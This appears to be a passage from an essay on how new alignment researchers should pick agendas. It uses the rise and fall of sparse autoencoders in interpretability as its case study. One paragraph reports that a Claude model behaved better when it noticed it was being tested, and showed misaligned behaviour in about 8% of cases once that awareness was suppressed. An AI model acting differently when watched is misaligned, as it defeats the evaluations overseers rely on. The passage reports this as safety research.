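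Perez changed his mind because of adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems working properly when someone is deliberately trying to make them fail. Academics had worked on it for years, mostly without alignment in mind, and he found much of their work directly useful. He thought this was also true to some extent of research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

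For an unfamiliar area, he now suggests a day or so of quick, critical reading. He would follow up anything relevant, because other people have already done the work of learning it. If nothing is relevant, one's own experiments will be more useful.

Perez's interviewer, Mikita Balesni, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo, suspected that both Perez and the field had changed. Someone starting a project in 2024 had dozens of posts and papers to read and many people to talk to. Perez agreed that reading becomes more important as this work accumulates.

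Perez's other examples show that the amount of earlier work isn't the only thing that matters:

| State of the area | Perez's example | What he would do first |
|---|---|---|
| Much relevant work exists | Robustness of image classifiers | Spend more time reading |
| New models make many easy discoveries possible | Language models around the time of GPT-3 | Try quick experiments |
| Researchers don't know what would be worth demonstrating | Deliberately misaligned models built for study | Think and talk to people |

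A new area can still call for thinking before experiments. Perez said that someone trying a completely new method should think harder about which problem it would solve. Quick experiments suit a new area when researchers don't yet know what models do, but not when they don't yet know what they should be trying to find out.

These differences make the claim that alignment is preparadigmatic too broad to settle what Ines should do this month. In robustness, she could learn accepted methods from papers and test her work against existing attacks. In agent foundations, she would have to decide whose definition of an agent to use, and other researchers might reject that definition.

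### The bet on sparse autoencoders

In interpretability, many people recently committed to one method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that represents a larger model's internal numbers as a combination of a few items from a long list, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those items. Researchers hope each item, called a feature, corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

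If the method worked well, researchers could read a model's thoughts from a list of familiar concepts, which would make many other interpretability tasks easier. According to the summary of Nanda's interview with Wiblin, it was the field's biggest bet. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from early 2025, calls it interpretability's "hot topic" for the previous year and a half. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on it.

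Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations from only a few features. They had no list of the model's true concepts to check the features against, and they seldom compared the method with simpler ones on a practical task.

Two junior researchers in Nanda's MATS stream, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, set out to do this. They used probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal numbers, and tested them under difficult conditions where they expected sparse autoencoders to help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. The method also seemed good at finding flaws in datasets, until the researchers got similar results with simpler tools.

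*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early results repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong, simple method for comparison. They found this discouraging because they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

Nanda's team ran a related test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. The team wanted to use a probe to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests with tricks that weren't in the probe's training data. The test also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected a probe that used a few recognisable concepts to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to cope better with new tricks.

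An ordinary probe that used all the internal numbers worked almost perfectly, even on the new tricks. A probe that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The test slightly favoured the ordinary probe, because the team had used sparse autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns from the data. But they thought they could probably have found those patterns in other ways. The team changed direction because other groups had also found disappointing results, on tasks such as removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour, and because clear successes were rare. They didn't think their own result was enough to justify the change.

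Later work gave a reason to doubt the usual measure of progress. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They report that three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from artificial data, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the right features.

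*Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders may be weak when researchers already know which concept they want, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. That would explain many of the mixed results. Researchers who want to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe, but they can't do this for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

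### How Nanda's team changed direction

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues said their team would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. By December the change was much broader. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up its aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. At about the same time, Nanda gave a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

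The team now starts from a problem that matters for making AGI go well and picks a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should show whether the work is helping. It tries the simplest method first. For exploratory projects, it aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction shows any promise.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some existing tests, partly because it was good at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to noticing a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Beginners practise almost the same technique in Nanda's happy-and-sad exercise.

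Google DeepMind's researchers also admitted to "significant tactical errors". Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* had drawn them to sparse autoencoders, but in the first six months after it came out they learned little about whether the method would work. They thought they would have moved much faster if they had measured progress on practical tasks, and that without such tasks they would have struggled to conclude that the method deserved less investment.

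By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that if researchers judge interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever did well on the task, even if nobody understands the model any better.

### What an early committer lost and kept

Suppose Ines had joined this work in early 2024 and spent the year designing sparse autoencoders that reconstructed a model's activations more accurately. By the following spring, a leading team would have concluded that this accuracy was a poor guide to how useful the autoencoders were. Much of her year's research would have lost its direct value, and some of her detailed knowledge of how to train these networks would have become less useful.

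She would also have missed a chance to work on something newer. Google DeepMind's researchers now think it is much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying sparse autoencoders, because fewer people have explored reasoning models.

But she would have kept most of her skills. The team says that interpretability researchers are good at manipulating a model's internals, investigating strange behaviour in depth, and designing experiments to test competing explanations, and that these skills are useful elsewhere in safety research. The team has an incentive to believe this, since its members have these skills. It also has access to leading models and could change direction together. A PhD student with a thesis on sparse autoencoders and a supervisor who still believed in them would find the change harder.

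Kantamneni and Engels did better than the imaginary Ines, although they worked on the same method. They joined a mentor's agenda, tested one of its main assumptions, and published the negative result at a leading machine learning conference. They didn't get the result they had hoped for, but they learned how easily a weak comparison can mislead researchers. It helped that their mentor was willing to accept the result. A junior researcher whose mentor's career depended on the method might have felt pressure to keep looking for a task where it outperformed the alternatives.

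Surveying the field first might not have saved Ines from the bad year. In early 2024, a careful reader would have found a lot of excitement about sparse autoencoders and little criticism of them. Even a year later, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* described published negative results as surprisingly few. Some people had doubts, and the DeepMind researchers thank Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". But Ines would have had to find such critics and recognise that they were right when most specialists disagreed.

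Nanda told Wiblin that he had become less confident that he could predict which approach to interpretability would work. A beginner with six months of reading is unlikely to predict this better than he can.

She could still have asked what sparse autoencoders, if they work, will let people do that they can't do now. Answering that would have taken an afternoon and led her towards the kind of test that Kantamneni and Engels ran. She would have needed both some thought about the theory of change and some experimental skill, and joining the agenda was a reasonable way to get the skill.

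### Hands-on work without a paradigm

In Kuhn's example of a preparadigmatic field, the rival schools of optics collected observations and developed techniques that Newton later used. Their members didn't need the right theory of light to discover something that a better theory would have to explain. The example therefore doesn't support telling newcomers to such a field to put off experiments until they have their own picture of the problem, which Wentworth's argument can suggest.

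People without a paradigm can also make useful things. Craftsmen were able to make spectacles for several centuries before Newton because a customer could try on a pair and say at once whether it helped. Alignment researchers can check some of their work similarly, for instance by measuring whether a probe catches harmful requests. But they can't yet check whether a method will work on AI systems more capable than today's, and the first failure might be a disaster.

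Two commenters on Google DeepMind's post, apparently Ngo and Shah, disagreed about how much this matters. Ngo thought asking for a theory of change, or for results within ten years, steers researchers away from the most important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a method would succeed.

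Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from smaller steps. He thought that work on oversight, monitoring and AI control could determine whether a catastrophe happens, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Another commenter, apparently Nanda, largely agreed with Shah, and didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought smaller steps could greatly reduce the risk. Ngo accepted that such work might reduce the risk, but thought this would require luck and that the work could also do harm.

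If Shah is right, the lack of a paradigm is a much weaker reason to avoid existing agendas, because people can make AI safer without one. If Ngo is right, somebody has to look for deeper principles, though they could still start with experiments. Interpretability was one of roughly two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, along with agent foundations.

### Busy agendas

An agenda can have many researchers, papers and open problems before it is mature enough to need mainly execution. Sparse autoencoders had all of these in 2024. Researchers could propose a new design, show that it reconstructed a model's activations more accurately, and publish the improvement, but they hadn't established that reconstruction accuracy tracked anything they cared about.

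Popularity is weak evidence that an agenda is promising if easy agendas also become popular. Suppose Ines thinks that 30% of agendas are promising, that a promising one has an 80% chance of attracting many researchers, and that an unpromising one has a 60% chance because some of them are easy to work on. When she learns that an agenda is popular, her confidence in it should rise only to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 36%.

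Popularity isn't evidence against an agenda, and Wentworth's story about Bob doesn't show that debate is useless. Popular agendas are good places to learn because they have more mentors and better teaching materials. Their researchers can also correct their own mistakes. Interpretability researchers went from the first excitement about sparse autoencoders to a serious set of negative results in roughly a year and a half, and people who had worked on the method produced many of those results.

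Ines can learn more by asking a mentor what result would persuade them to drop their agenda, and whether anyone has looked for it. In early 2024, someone working on sparse autoencoders might have said they would stop if simpler methods did just as well on practical tasks, and that hardly anyone had checked.
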